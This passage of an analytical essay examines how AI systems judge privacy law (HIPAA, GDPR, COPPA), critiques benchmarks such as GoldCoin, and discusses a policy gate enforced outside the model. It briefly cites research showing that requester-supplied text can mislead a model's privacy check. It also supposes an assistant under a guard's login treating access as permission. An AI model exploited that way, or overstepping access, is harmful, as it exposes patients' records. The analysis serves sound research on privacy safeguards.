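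Comparing two models is just as hard. A second model would have to catch at least 15 of the same 20 cases before the difference could be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Researchers would need about 380 prohibited cases to measure a rate near 45 per cent to within 5 percentage points.

Even this calculation treats the 20 cases as a random sample of HIPAA violations, which they aren't, because of how they reached the courts.

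Thornton and colleagues ran the court cases only once, which adds further noise to those results. In the synthetic clinic, they had each configuration label the same documents five times, and between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 resulting access decisions changed from one run to another.

Li and colleagues repeated some of their tests, with uneven results. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.7 per cent on HIPAA in their main results but averaged 55.5 per cent over three later runs of what they describe as the same set-up. Asking GPT-4o-mini to plan its steps cut its GDPR score from 92.0 to 65.7 per cent, but it averaged 82.3 per cent with three other wordings of that request.

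Some of that drop may come from the limit on answer length rather than from poor legal judgment. Li and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens and marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it. The planning prompt puts the verdict at the end, so a model that planned at length may have run out of tokens before reaching it.

### Facts written after the verdict

Judges already know the outcome when they write up the facts of a case, so they tend to include what the ruling depends on and omit the rest. GoldCoin removed the courts' reasoning from the HIPAA cases, but it couldn't restore any facts the judges had left out.

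The summaries of the GDPR cases sometimes contain the verdict. Li and colleagues print a case in which a company sends a person advertising emails. The person invokes their data protection rights to stop them, and the company "failed to properly process these requests". The legal question is whether the company handled the requests properly, so a model can get the answer from the word "failed" alone. The prohibited GDPR cases average 56 words, which leaves little room for facts in the company's favour.

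An assistant deciding whether to send a file has to work out which details matter from a mailbox or a set of records, without such a summary.

### Cases a model may have seen before

Court decisions and regulators' fines are public, and the GoldCoin cases have been online since 2024. A model may therefore have been trained on a case, or even its label. Li and colleagues allude to this possibility when they say that models are unlikely to have seen the AI Act stories and so have to rely on reasoning. All but one of the models in their direct test scored at least 17 points lower on the AI Act than on the GDPR.

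That gap doesn't prove that the models memorised the GDPR cases, because the AI Act set's three evenly balanced answers and less coherent stories would also lower the scores. A better test would change one decisive fact in a real case, such as whether the patient signed an authorisation, and check whether the model's verdict changes. A model that had merely memorised the case would probably repeat the original ruling.

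### Synthetic cases that are too easy, or wrong

Synthetic cases avoid the problem of memorization and can be balanced, but their quality varies. In the Privacy Checklist tests, five open models with keyword search averaged 78.5 per cent on the real HIPAA cases and 91.5 per cent on GoldCoin's synthetic set. Two postgraduates with law degrees compared 50 pairs of real and synthetic cases for Li and colleagues. They judged the real case more complex in 93 per cent of comparisons and more authentic in 85 per cent.

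Some of the AI Act stories have the opposite problem and are hard for the wrong reason. One, about an AI system called EmotionSense, is labelled "prohibited" because the system in the questionnaire uses biometric categorisation and social scoring. But the story that GPT-4o wrote describes software that reads people's emotions from their faces for customer service, security and health care, and it never mentions social scoring. The AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, so a careful lawyer given this story might well disagree with the label.

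Li and colleagues present EmotionSense as an example of GPT-4o generally following the questionnaire, though they acknowledge that the stories lack coherence. If many stories omit the fact that decided their label, a low score on this set is weak evidence of how well a model understands the AI Act.

### Verdicts and actions

In all these tests, the model receives a description of a disclosure and the name of the law to consider, then gives a verdict. An AI agent that handles someone's email gets no such prompt, so it has to recognize on its own, while working on another task, that attaching a file to a reply is a disclosure.

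A model that would answer a legal question about privacy correctly can still mishandle information when it acts. Researchers have begun to study this difference with PrivacyLens and other tests, though mostly without using statutes. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) cites Privacy in Action, which compares models' judgments about information flows with their behavior in realistic workflows, and AgentDAM, which tests agents that use websites.

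A legal version of such a test could give an agent a hospital's inbox with a few unlawful requests among many routine ones, then count the records it wrongly sends and those it wrongly withholds. Lawyers would need to label the requests using only the information the agent sees.

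## What does a statute leave for others to decide?

The HIPAA Privacy Rule permits many disclosures but requires very few, so when a disclosure is permitted, a clinic can usually still choose whether to make it. Even a model that always interpreted HIPAA correctly would therefore often be unable to determine who should receive a record.

Organisations outside health care face similar choices. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines the policies under which major US AI companies volunteer users' conversations to the authorities. It treats each later transfer as a new information flow. When the police pass a conversation to prosecutors, for example, the purpose changes from harm prevention to punishment. A company deciding whether to disclose a conversation has reason to consider these later transfers too.

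### Which nurse may open which chart?

Suppose a clinic has two nurses, Dana and Ruth, and a patient only Dana cares for. HIPAA doesn't let Ruth open his chart out of curiosity. But nurses cover for one another, so the clinic has to decide whether to give Ruth access in case she needs it.

The relevant rule is the minimum-necessary standard in section 164.502(b). NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises the Department of Health and Human Services, explains that the standard exists because people care how much of their information others share, as well as whether others share any of it.

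The standard applies when the clinic's own staff use the chart for treatment, as HHS confirms in *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery of quality health care*. It doesn't apply when one provider discloses information to another for treatment, so the clinic could send the whole chart to a specialist. In this respect the Rule regulates Ruth's access more closely than the specialist's.

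Section 164.514(d), reprinted in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, requires the clinic to identify which people or classes of people on its staff need access, which categories of information they need, and any appropriate conditions on that access. The clinic must then make reasonable efforts to limit access accordingly. The regulation doesn't list these classes or categories itself. HHS gives the clinic "substantial discretion" on the grounds that the clinic knows best who needs what information.

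One clinic might therefore let every nurse open every patient's entire chart. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* gives a similar example, in which doctors and nurses involved in treatment can see whole records "as needed". The clinic's policy must state this explicitly and justify it. Another clinic might limit each nurse to the patients assigned to her. Ruth could open the chart in the first clinic but not in the second, and both clinics could be complying with HIPAA.

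Real policies can be broad. UW–Madison, a university whose staff provide health care, lists nurses, physicians, athletic trainers and dieticians among the staff whose direct care of a patient may justify access to the whole record.

In the notation DeYoung and colleagues used, this part of HIPAA would need a condition such as

role(n) ∈ A(t)

where n is the nurse, t is the type of information, and A is the clinic's table of the roles that need each type. Their formula for the GLBA left one number open, the time a customer has to reply to a notice. Here the whole table is open. A model trained on the statute can learn that a clinic needs such a table, but not what a particular clinic has put in it.

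Researchers who test AI agents also need to fill this gap. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark that checks which personal information an agent looks at during a task, uses HIPAA and the GDPR to identify personal or sensitive attributes. It uses a separate protocol to determine which of them the task requires.

### When state law is stricter

Federal health privacy rules normally override a contrary state law. Section 160.203(b) of the eCFR's *Preemption of State Law* exempts state laws that protect the privacy of health information and are "more stringent" than HIPAA. A state law can qualify by prohibiting a disclosure that HIPAA permits, but not by blocking a disclosure to the patient or one that HHS requires to check compliance.

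A clinic can often obey both HIPAA and a stricter state law by not disclosing. HHS's *Does a more protective state law preempt by the Privacy Rule* gives the example of a state law that bars disclosing a person's HIV status where HIPAA would permit it. HHS sees no conflict, because HIPAA sets a minimum level of protection and doesn't require that disclosure. State law can also require disclosure, since section 160.203(c) preserves state laws on reporting disease, child abuse, births and deaths.

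Now suppose that the patient's chart contains an HIV test result and the clinic is in New York. The state's public health law, published in the New York State Senate's *Confidentiality and disclosure*, prohibits sharing such information, with a list of exceptions. An employee of a health facility may receive it if three conditions hold:

- the facility itself may obtain the information;
- the employee has permission to access medical records;
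- the employee provides care to that patient, or processes records for billing.

Dana can meet these conditions, but Ruth can't while she has no part in the patient's care, even if the clinic's HIPAA policy lets every nurse open every chart. That may change during a shift if Dana calls her in to help with him.

The New York law still depends on the clinic's own decisions, because one of its conditions is permission to access records. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Health care provider and health facility policy and procedures* requires each facility to keep a list of the job titles, and the functions within them, that carry access to HIV information. The stricter law limits which lists are lawful, but the clinic still chooses among them.

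California's *Civil Code section 56.101* leaves a similar gap. It requires certain businesses that store records on abortion, contraception or gender-affirming care to develop ways to limit access to people "who are authorized" to see them, so someone has to decide who is authorized. The California Assembly's *AB 2448* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would clarify that these businesses must enable such access limits and keep the information separate.

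A system built only on HIPAA can correctly label a disclosure "permitted" under HIPAA even when New York law prohibits it. A programmer could add the New York law as another negative norm under Barth and colleagues' combining rule, but deciding which state laws to add is harder. In guidance archived in 2008, HHS declined to determine whether particular state laws are more stringent than the Privacy Rule, so a clinic's lawyers must decide.

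### A gate between the model and the records

*Privacy Conductor* is designed for decisions like the one about Ruth. A language model answers questions using an organisation's documents, but it can access them only through a program that Thornton and colleagues call a gate. A policy authority, the person or body responsible for the rules, decides in advance who may see what. The gate applies those decisions, so the model receives only what the person asking is allowed to see.

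Each document has a label with two fields that affect the decision. One is its sensitivity level, such as "internal", "financial" or "clinical sensitive". The other is a list of the roles that may receive it. The authority also records which patients or employees each requester has a legitimate connection with. The gate lets requester r receive document d only if

valid(ρ) ∧ ρ ∈ roles(d) ∧ (open(d) ∨ subject(d) ∈ assigned(r))

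Here ρ is the requester's current role, and valid(ρ) means that the role applies in the setting where the requester is acting. A doctor doing administrative work, for example, doesn't have a doctor's access. The term open(d) is true for documents, such as staff schedules, whose sensitivity level requires no connection to a particular person.

Under this formula, Dana can read her patient's prescription if the role "nurse" is on the document's list, but Ruth can't until someone assigns the patient to her. In the invented clinic that Thornton and colleagues used, neither nurse can read the patient's mental health assessment, because the policy reserves such records for doctors. HIPAA doesn't impose that restriction on ordinary mental health records.

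Rephrasing a request doesn't change what the gate releases. But the gate can't check a request's purpose, so Dana can open her own patient's chart out of curiosity. It also releases or withholds each document as a whole, so a billing clerk who needs one code from a page receives either the whole page, including the diagnosis, or nothing.

Thornton and colleagues say that the policy authority could be a person, an organisation or "legislation such as HIPAA". But HIPAA couldn't be the only authority, because it leaves the clinic to fill in the role lists.

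### Labels written by models

Writing labels by hand takes time, so an organisation might have a model label each document once and let the gate enforce the labels. Thornton and colleagues tested this on 105 synthetic documents from the clinic, including lab reports, insurance claims and salary letters. Ten of the 24 requesters were patients. The rest worked for the clinic: four doctors, four nurses, and two each of billing specialists, HR managers and IT contractors. Pairing every requester with every document gave 2,520 information flows.

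A person wrote the labels, and a model generated documents to fit them. 259 flows were allowed under those labels and 2,261 were not. The gate reproduced every decision, which shows only that the software works as designed.

The researchers then replaced the person's labels with labels from the seven model configurations they also tried on HIPAA court cases. Each model received the document, definitions of the sensitivity levels and roles, and some guidance, such as sending financial records to billing staff and restricting mental health records to doctors, but not the original labels. The table compares each model's first set of labels with the person's, and the last column shows how many decisions varied when the model labelled the same documents five times.

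| Model | Sensitivity level matched (%) | Role list matched (%) | Flows wrongly released | Flows wrongly refused | Decisions that varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78 | 55 | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended thinking | 83 | 57 | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82 | 52 | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84 | 30 | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 23 | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 80 | 11 | 26 | 28 |
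| GPT-5.4-nano | 82 | 69 | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models did much better on sensitivity levels than on most role lists. They were told each document's type, which was enough to determine the level for 90 of the 105 documents. The role list records a decision that may not be clear from the document's contents. When the researchers restored the original label fields one at a time, they traced every wrongly released document to its role list.

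A role list counts as wrong if it has even one role too many or too few, so GPT-5.4's figure of 23 per cent looks worse than its practical effect. Its labels changed only 109 of the 2,520 decisions. But most of those decisions were easy refusals, such as when an HR manager asked for a lab report. GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 100 of the 259 legitimate requests, or 39 per cent, which is too many for a clinic to work with.

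The gate's decisions also varied from run to run. Using labels from Opus 4.8, it wrongly released between 34 and 57 flows, depending on which of the five runs the labels came from. With Haiku 4.5, 124 decisions varied, and 62 of them were on legitimate requests, nearly a quarter of all legitimate requests. Taking the majority answer from five runs didn't reliably help. With Sonnet 5, it led to 66 wrongful releases, more than in any single run.

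Every model changed some decisions. The experiment can't show which company's models are more consistent, because the researchers turned off random sampling for the OpenAI models where they could but ran the Anthropic models on default settings.

### Should an institution write the policy?

Thornton and colleagues conclude that accountable people should write the policy and a program outside the model should enforce it. The case for having accountable people write the policy is weaker than it appears from the table.

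One person wrote all the original labels, so Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate model errors from ordinary human disagreement. If a second person given the same instructions had matched 60 per cent of the role lists, Opus 4.8's 55 per cent would look fairly normal. The instructions left room for disagreement because they required *all* the roles that legitimately applied but also the *minimum* necessary. The variation between runs doesn't depend on the original labels, but the experiment doesn't show how much a person's labels would vary.

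GPT-5.4-mini matched 80 per cent of the lists, so the documents and guidance contained much of the information needed to produce them. The experiment requires a model both to choose a policy and to apply it to documents. If a clinic has already decided that billing staff may see insurance claims, the model only has to recognise an insurance claim, and better models may do that well.

The argument for having an accountable person choose the policy, by contrast, doesn't depend on the scores. If HIPAA allows a clinic either to let Ruth open the chart or to deny her access, a more capable model can't discover which policy is correct. Someone has to choose, and patients and regulators need to know whom to hold responsible. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (Dhiman, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, similarly treats the trade-off between privacy and usefulness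 as a governance decision that an organisation should record.

An accountable person can still write a bad policy. The models' instructions mention only public materials as something patients may receive, although HIPAA requires a clinic to give patients access to their own records. A real clinic could provide those records through its records office, but if it had no route outside the gate, a gate with this policy would refuse every patient's lawful request.

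Other work supports the second half of the conclusion, enforcement outside the model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) found that a requester can mislead a model's privacy check when the check relies on text the requester supplies, and a stated legal purpose is such text. HIPAA already requires the clinic to verify the identity and authority of a requester it doesn't know before most disclosures, and the clinic may rely on the requester's documents only where that is reasonable.

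Thornton and colleagues also suggest a compromise, which they haven't tested, in which a model drafts the descriptive parts of each label, a responsible person checks the role list, and the gate enforces the result. How well it works would depend partly on whether the person really checks the lists before approving them.

### Requests that no policy covers

The rival view is that a system has to judge each information flow in its circumstances, because nobody can write rules for every case in advance. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* criticises attempts to encode contextual integrity as a fixed set of norms, since the theory is supposed to help people adapt norms as technology and society change. But it doesn't propose leaving these judgments to a model, and it agrees with Shvartzshnaider and Duddu that contextual integrity needs more than algorithms.

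Suppose Dana falls ill during a night shift and her patient gets worse. Ruth takes over, but nobody has updated the assignments, so the gate blocks Ruth's access to the chart. The gate can process every request because it denies whatever the policy doesn't allow, but this denial puts the patient at risk.

The clinic doesn't need a model to decide this case. It could let Ruth override the refusal in an emergency and have someone review her access afterwards, much as DeYoung and colleagues recommended for conditions that software can't check. That works if overrides are rare, but if staff need one every hour, reviewers will struggle to keep up and the policy needs changing.

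The case for using a model's judgment is stronger once the gate has released a document. Suppose a doctor who is allowed to see a patient's whole chart asks an AI assistant to write a referral letter to a physiotherapist about the patient's knee. The chart also mentions an old episode of depression. HIPAA would let the doctor send everything, because the letter is for treatment, and the gate controls only what the assistant receives, not what it writes. Whoever drafts the letter therefore has to decide whether to mention the depression.

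*Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a computer for a user, points out that they face such a decision every time they summarise, forward or reply. Instructions like "send the open tabs" don't specify what to leave out. A clinic can't write a rule for each of these messages, and an assistant that asked about every sentence would save the doctor little time.

HIPAA doesn't rely only on fixed rules. Where the minimum-necessary standard applies, a clinic can handle routine disclosures with standard protocols, but section 164.514(d)(3) requires it to develop criteria for all other disclosures and review each of those requests individually. An automated check that only looks up roles in a stored list can't do that review. A model might help, but the clinic remains responsible for the result.

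Some recent designs give the model a limited part in the decision. In *Judging Before Propagation* (2026), a model judges each proposed flow of information between AI agents. It reads the text instead of relying on its label, so it could notice a diagnosis in a document marked as harmless. But a trusted source supplies the conditions for sharing, the recipient's task and the applicable norms, so the model applies a standard it did not set.

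*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) lets the user's present request narrow a standing permission. An agent may act only if the standing policy allows the action and the present request justifies it. Because both conditions must hold, misreading the request can't give the agent access that the policy withholds. A misreading can still block a useful action or leave the agent with more of its standing access than the task needs.

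For the referral letter, this approach might let the assistant open the knee surgeon's notes but not the psychiatric ones. It wouldn't control every later use of what the assistant has read, as the paper acknowledges. It also wouldn't help Ruth, because even an urgent request can't widen the policy. She would still need someone with authority to assign her the patient, or an override the clinic had set up beforehand.

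## When do legal compliance and social appropriateness come apart?

An information flow can be lawful or unlawful, and the people concerned can find it acceptable or unacceptable. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations. In two of the examples, people disagree about whether the flow was acceptable.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | A smart toy sends data to its maker after a parent gives verifiable consent | Pharmacies give police prescription records without a warrant (disputed) |
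| Unlawful | A parish volunteer mentions a colleague's injured foot on a website (disputed) | Hospital security guards read patients' records out of curiosity |

### Smart toys and their owners' parents

The best evidence about lawful sharing that nobody minds comes from surveys, because such sharing rarely reaches a court or a newspaper. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires online services aimed at children under 13 to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting a child's information. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation*, Apthorpe, Varghese and Feamster (2019) asked American parents how acceptable they found the data that internet-connected toys send.

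The researchers combined five devices, such as a smart doll and a toy robot, with 12 types of information, two recipients (the manufacturer and a third-party service provider) and a list of conditions taken mostly from the Federal Trade Commission's guide to COPPA. After removing unrealistic combinations, they had 1,056 flows. Each parent rated 33 of them, all about the same device and type of information, from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The final sample was 195 parents, so only about six rated each flow.

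Adding a condition from COPPA raised the average rating by 0.73 points. Flows with such a condition mostly scored at or above neutral, while the same flows with no stated condition mostly scored below it. Parents gave more weight to notice and consent than to confidentiality and security, by 0.43 points. The notice condition "if its privacy policy permits it" scored 0.53 points below the others in its group.

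Apthorpe and colleagues conclude that COPPA generally matches parents' norms. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that parents value the kinds of safeguards COPPA requires. Each question mentioned at most one condition, but COPPA imposes several at once, so a flow that meets the stated condition may still be unlawful. For example, a toy that deletes a child's video may have recorded it without consent. A flow with no stated condition isn't necessarily unlawful, because the question leaves out whether the parent agreed.

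The averages also mask differences by parents' age and by type of information. Parents under 45 rated all the flows 0.48 on average, while older parents rated them −0.17. Flows about a child's birthday scored below neutral under 10 of the 15 COPPA-related conditions, though only 11 parents rated them.

Parents who had heard of COPPA rated information flows 0.75 points more acceptable than those who hadn't. Apthorpe and colleagues worry that the law gives these parents false reassurance, since many toys probably violate it. If they are right, some of the acceptance they measured depends on parents believing that companies obey the law.

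### Prescription records and the police

In December 2023, three members of the US Congress reported on how eight large pharmacy companies handle police demands for prescription records. Unless state law required a warrant, all eight would accept a subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval. HIPAA allows this, since section 164.512(f) permits disclosures to the police under several kinds of subpoena as well as warrants.

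The members of Congress thought the police should need a warrant and asked HHS to change the rule. An investigator looking into prescription fraud could reply that subpoenas are a normal part of the job. The complaint came from politicians, not a survey of patients, so it shows that using subpoenas this way is controversial but not that most patients object.

### A colleague's injured foot

At the end of 1998, Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda, set up web pages with information for parishioners. According to Out-Law News, she made the site for a computer course. She described herself and 18 colleagues in a mildly humorous way, including their jobs and hobbies. She mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds.

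A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor, then about €450, for failing to notify the data protection authority, sending data to other countries without authorisation, and processing sensitive data (the foot injury and the part-time work). She appealed, and the appeal court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor.

The European Court of Justice held that Lindqvist processed health data when she mentioned a colleague's injury on her website, and that the website was not a purely personal activity, according to the Court's 2003 press release, *The Court Rules for the First Time*. *ECJ pronounces on Swedish data abuse*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, concludes that she needed her colleague's prior express consent to mention the injury there.

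In Lindqvist, the European Court of Justice held that loading a page onto the internet does not count as a transfer of data to every country where people can read it. It left national courts to balance data protection against freedom of expression. Out-Law News reported that the Court had found Lindqvist in breach of the directive, but the Court only interpreted the law and left the verdict on her conduct to the Swedish courts.

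The full judgment records that Lindqvist hadn't told her colleagues about the pages, and that she took them down when she learned that some colleagues disliked them. Many people would find a friendly remark about a colleague's foot harmless, and it may have been normal in conversation with fellow parishioners after church. But on the website, anyone with an internet connection could read it.

### Security guards in the medical records

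In 2023 Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, in Washington State, agreed to pay $240,000 to settle an investigation into staff snooping on patients' records. According to HHS (2023), 23 security guards in the emergency department had used their own logins to open the files of 419 people without a job-related purpose. The files included addresses, insurance information and some treatment notes. HHS says the hospital also agreed to update its procedures and train its staff.

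Law and expectations agree here because both depend largely on whether the guard needed the file for his work. The HHS official in charge of HIPAA enforcement calls improper access by current and former staff "a recurring issue across the healthcare industry" (Commins, 2023, *WA Hospital Fined $240K After Nosy ER Guards Probe Patient Records*).

The hospital's software gave the guards access. An AI assistant running under a guard's login would have had the same access, and would have repeated the violation if it treated access as permission.

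### Laws that cover only some parties

GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts and online medical appointments, is harder to place in the table. According to the FTC, which took action against it in 2023, GoodRx promised users that it would never share their health information with advertisers, then sent details of their prescriptions and health conditions to Facebook, Google and others. In August 2019, it compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease, and uploaded their email addresses and phone numbers to Facebook to show them health advertisements.

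HIPAA would normally have required a hospital to get each patient's written authorisation before doing this with their records. But HIPAA binds only covered entities and their business associates, and the FTC instead used rules for businesses outside it. *GoodRx Enforcement Action Signals FTC's Invigorated Commitment to Health Privacy*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes an ordinary day in which someone uses a meditation app, looks up drug prices and prints a pharmacy coupon. Most or all of the resulting health data falls outside HIPAA.

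GoodRx's conduct could be unlawful even though HIPAA did not cover it. The FTC alleged that the company had deceived its users, which the FTC Act forbids. It also alleged that GoodRx had violated the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires businesses outside HIPAA to notify their customers of certain breaches (JURIST, *US financial watchdog orders $1.5M fine in first action*, 2023). GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. The correct verdict on the same flow is therefore "not applicable" under HIPAA and, if the allegations are true, "prohibited" under the FTC Act.

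Even working out which law applied could be difficult. The FTC said GoodRx displayed a seal that falsely suggested the company complied with HIPAA. A model relying on the seal could have treated the site as covered by HIPAA.

### The household exemption

Some laws deliberately leave out certain activities. The GDPR exempts personal and household activity, using the same wording as the 1995 directive. The European Court of Justice (2003) read the directive's exemption as covering private and family life but not publishing information to an unlimited audience, so it did not apply to Lindqvist's website.

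The exemption therefore depends on the kind of activity, not on how much harm it does. Suppose a woman tells her brother in confidence that she has had a miscarriage, and he emails the news to the rest of the family. The GDPR doesn't apply to him, though his sister may never trust him again. Data protection law did cover Lindqvist's remark, which was probably less hurtful.

There are good reasons for the GDPR's household exemption. Few people would want a data protection authority to inspect family letters, and it would be hard to keep in touch with anyone if every personal email needed a lawful basis. But the exemption only leaves families to judge for themselves how to handle personal information. It doesn't mean that whatever they do is appropriate.

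If the brother has an AI assistant write the email, his own activity is still personal, so the exemption covers him. But according to the GDPR's preamble, the Regulation applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for such personal activities. The company behind the assistant may therefore need a lawful basis for processing the sister's health data, even though the brother doesn't.

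### Permissions and old rules

A law can also permit an information flow without recommending it, and the pharmacy companies used that discretion differently. Five of the eight had legal staff review police demands, while the other three told pharmacy staff to handle them in the store. Similarly, COPPA distinguishes a toy's manufacturer from third parties, but not one third party from another. Apthorpe and colleagues point out that a recipient whom parents would find completely unacceptable could therefore still get children's data lawfully.

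Other gaps come from the law's age. When the EU drafted its directive in 1995, few people had websites. The Court of Justice gave this as one reason for not treating Lindqvist's web pages as a transfer of data abroad. COPPA dates from 1998, and the FTC's guidance didn't explicitly mention connected toys until 2017.

A law's meaning can change while its words stay the same. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces First Enforcement Action Under Health Breach Notification Rule* calls the rule "long-dormant" and explains that people originally understood it to cover traditional data security breaches. In 2021 the FTC announced that an app also triggers the rule by disclosing sensitive health information without the user's authorisation. It first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx. By then GoodRx had been sharing data since at least 2017, and a consumer watchdog had exposed the practice in 2020.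 The FTC added the broader interpretation to the rule's text only in 2024.

A model that learned the FTC's original interpretation would not have identified a duty to tell GoodRx's users about the sharing. Most of those users would presumably have objected to the sharing long before the FTC changed its interpretation.

### Consent and what people expect

Many American privacy rules accept a person's consent, or just notice and a chance to opt out, as enough to make a flow lawful.

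Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, examined a common argument for this approach. Alan Westin, an influential privacy scholar, had divided the public into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned", which seems to support letting each person choose. Martin and Nissenbaum asked 569 people to rate how well various situations met their privacy expectations, and systematically varied who received the information and how the recipient used it.

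These two details mattered much more than Westin's categories. On average, even the "unconcerned" judged that the situations failed to meet their expectations, and people in all three groups had similar ideas of what counts as a violation. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that regulators don't need to rely on individual choice to accommodate different tastes, because people largely agree about which uses are inappropriate.

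Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They asked 300 American ChatGPT users to each rate the appropriateness of 30 scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the user had notice or a request for consent, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed. The average rating was 37.6 on a 100-point scale.

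Only the last three details had a clear effect, and the effects were small:

| Safeguard | Effect on appropriateness (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Request for consent in advance, compared with no notice | +4.2 |
| Anonymous conversations | +1.4 |
| Identifying details removed | +2.0 |

In a typical case, an American hospital received all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience of AI. The estimated acceptability of this sharing was 41.4 with all three safeguards and 33.8 without them. If 50 is neutral, as it was elsewhere in the survey, the sharing was unacceptable on average even with safeguards that a lawyer would welcome. Part of the reason may be that the descriptions said someone had asked the user for consent, but not that the user had agreed.

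Changing the recipient from a hospital to an insurance company or a technology firm made no detectable difference, and neither did changing the purpose from research to advertising. This result seems to contradict both Martin and Nissenbaum's findings and contextual integrity, which predicts that the recipient matters.

The study's design may explain the contradiction. Tran and colleagues drew the details of each scenario independently, so some people read about a hospital that wanted their conversations for fighting terrorism. The theory predicts that a recipient's effect depends on the purpose. A hospital assessing someone's mental health might seem more acceptable than one personalising advertisements, but averaging over all purposes can hide that difference. Tran and colleagues reported the average effect of each detail. They tested whether people's general privacy attitudes interacted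 with consent and location, but not whether recipients interacted with purposes.

All the descriptions also started with a conversation being shared outside ChatGPT. Tran and colleagues themselves suggest that respondents may have considered this wrong no matter who received the conversation.

Some of the published figures are unreliable too. The text lists only consent and anonymity as affecting appropriateness, but the results table shows a larger effect for removing identifying details than for anonymity. The table's appropriateness figures for location repeat figures for two of the recipients, which looks like a copying error. The finding that safeguards slightly increase appropriateness is probably sound, since consent and the removal of identifying details also reduced people's concern in a separate analysis.

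Forty-seven per cent of the respondents had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT. Tran and colleagues see a gap between people's worries and their behaviour. But someone can accept telling a chatbot about a rash and still object to the conversation being passed to an insurer, because these are different flows of information. Martin and Nissenbaum give this explanation for many supposed inconsistencies between what people say and what they do.

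Survey respondents rated their willingness to give a chatbot access to their email in exchange for more personalised answers at an average of 16.6 out of 100. Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised the average only to 24.7. A user who clicks "agree" when installing an assistant may give the company the consent it needs without being comfortable with everything the assistant then does.

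But surveys alone can't settle which information flows are appropriate. Apthorpe and colleagues point out that a law may protect a vulnerable minority whose situation most respondents don't understand, or may be intended to change people's norms. Even if most parishioners had enjoyed Lindqvist's website, the colleague with the injured foot could have had a good reason to object.

### What "not applicable" means

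Fan and colleagues used court cases to train GoldCoin's models to recognize when HIPAA doesn't apply. They found these cases by searching for "Privacy Violation" and sorting the results by relevance.

This was a reasonable choice, because privacy cases are harder to tell apart from HIPAA cases than parking fine cases would be. But it means that the models learned "not applicable" largely from cases in which someone may have had a serious privacy complaint. Some of these complaints may have succeeded under other laws, but the label doesn't record which.

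A program that checks several laws has to treat this verdict carefully. Let A₁ mean that the first law applies to a flow and P₁ mean that it permits the flow, and similarly for the other laws. With ¬ meaning "not", the flow is legally blocked if

(A₁ ∧ ¬P₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬P₂) ∨ …

So one applicable law that prohibits the flow is enough to block it. A law that doesn't apply makes its own bracket false, so it doesn't block the flow or override another law's prohibition. If the program contains only HIPAA, the formula is false for GoodRx's uploads to Facebook, and nothing blocks them. Adding the FTC Act makes the formula true, because GoodRx had promised not to share the data.

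If no law in the program's collection applies to a flow of information, the result means only that none of those laws prohibits it. A developer who treats "not applicable" as "permitted" turns the lack of a prohibition into an approval. Treating it as "prohibited" is no better, because the assistant would then refuse to help a patient email his own test results to his sister.

### What an assistant should do next

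When a law doesn't apply, an assistant can start by working out why. If the law doesn't cover the kind of organisation sending the information, as HIPAA didn't cover GoodRx, another law may well apply, and the assistant should look for one. If the activity is purely personal, more legal research probably won't help, and the assistant has to consider the relationship between the people involved and the terms on which they shared the information.

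*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a meeting that an AI system has to summarize for everyone who attended. Alice tells some colleagues that Kate is late because of a doctor's appointment and has serious health concerns, and says this should stay between them. Alice also mentions that the team has only $10,000 left, which everyone needs to know. Kate then joins the meeting.

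HIPAA doesn't apply to colleagues chatting at work, so it covers neither the budget nor Kate's health. The summary should include the budget and leave out Kate's health. No default rule for information outside HIPAA can produce that summary, because the rule would treat both facts alike. The assistant has to use Alice's request for confidentiality, the purpose of the meeting and everyone's need to know about the budget.

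When Mireshghallah and colleagues tested models on tasks of this kind, GPT-4 revealed the private information 39 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 57 per cent, even though the researchers had told both models to protect privacy. Both are now old, and newer models may do better.

The assistant can often act on what it knows, such as by sending a patient's own news to the person he chose or leaving what someone else said in confidence out of a summary. If it can't tell whether the information was confidential, or if a mistake would be hard to undo, it should ask the user before sending anything. The user's approval doesn't always make sharing appropriate. The brother in the earlier example would happily approve the email about his sister, but the assistant could at least point out that she had told him in confidence.

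It also helps to record the legal result separately from the decision to share. The entry "HIPAA: not applicable; shared at the user's request" shows an auditor that someone made a further judgment. If the entry just said "HIPAA check passed", an auditor could think the law had authorized the flow.

### Does learning the law improve social judgment?

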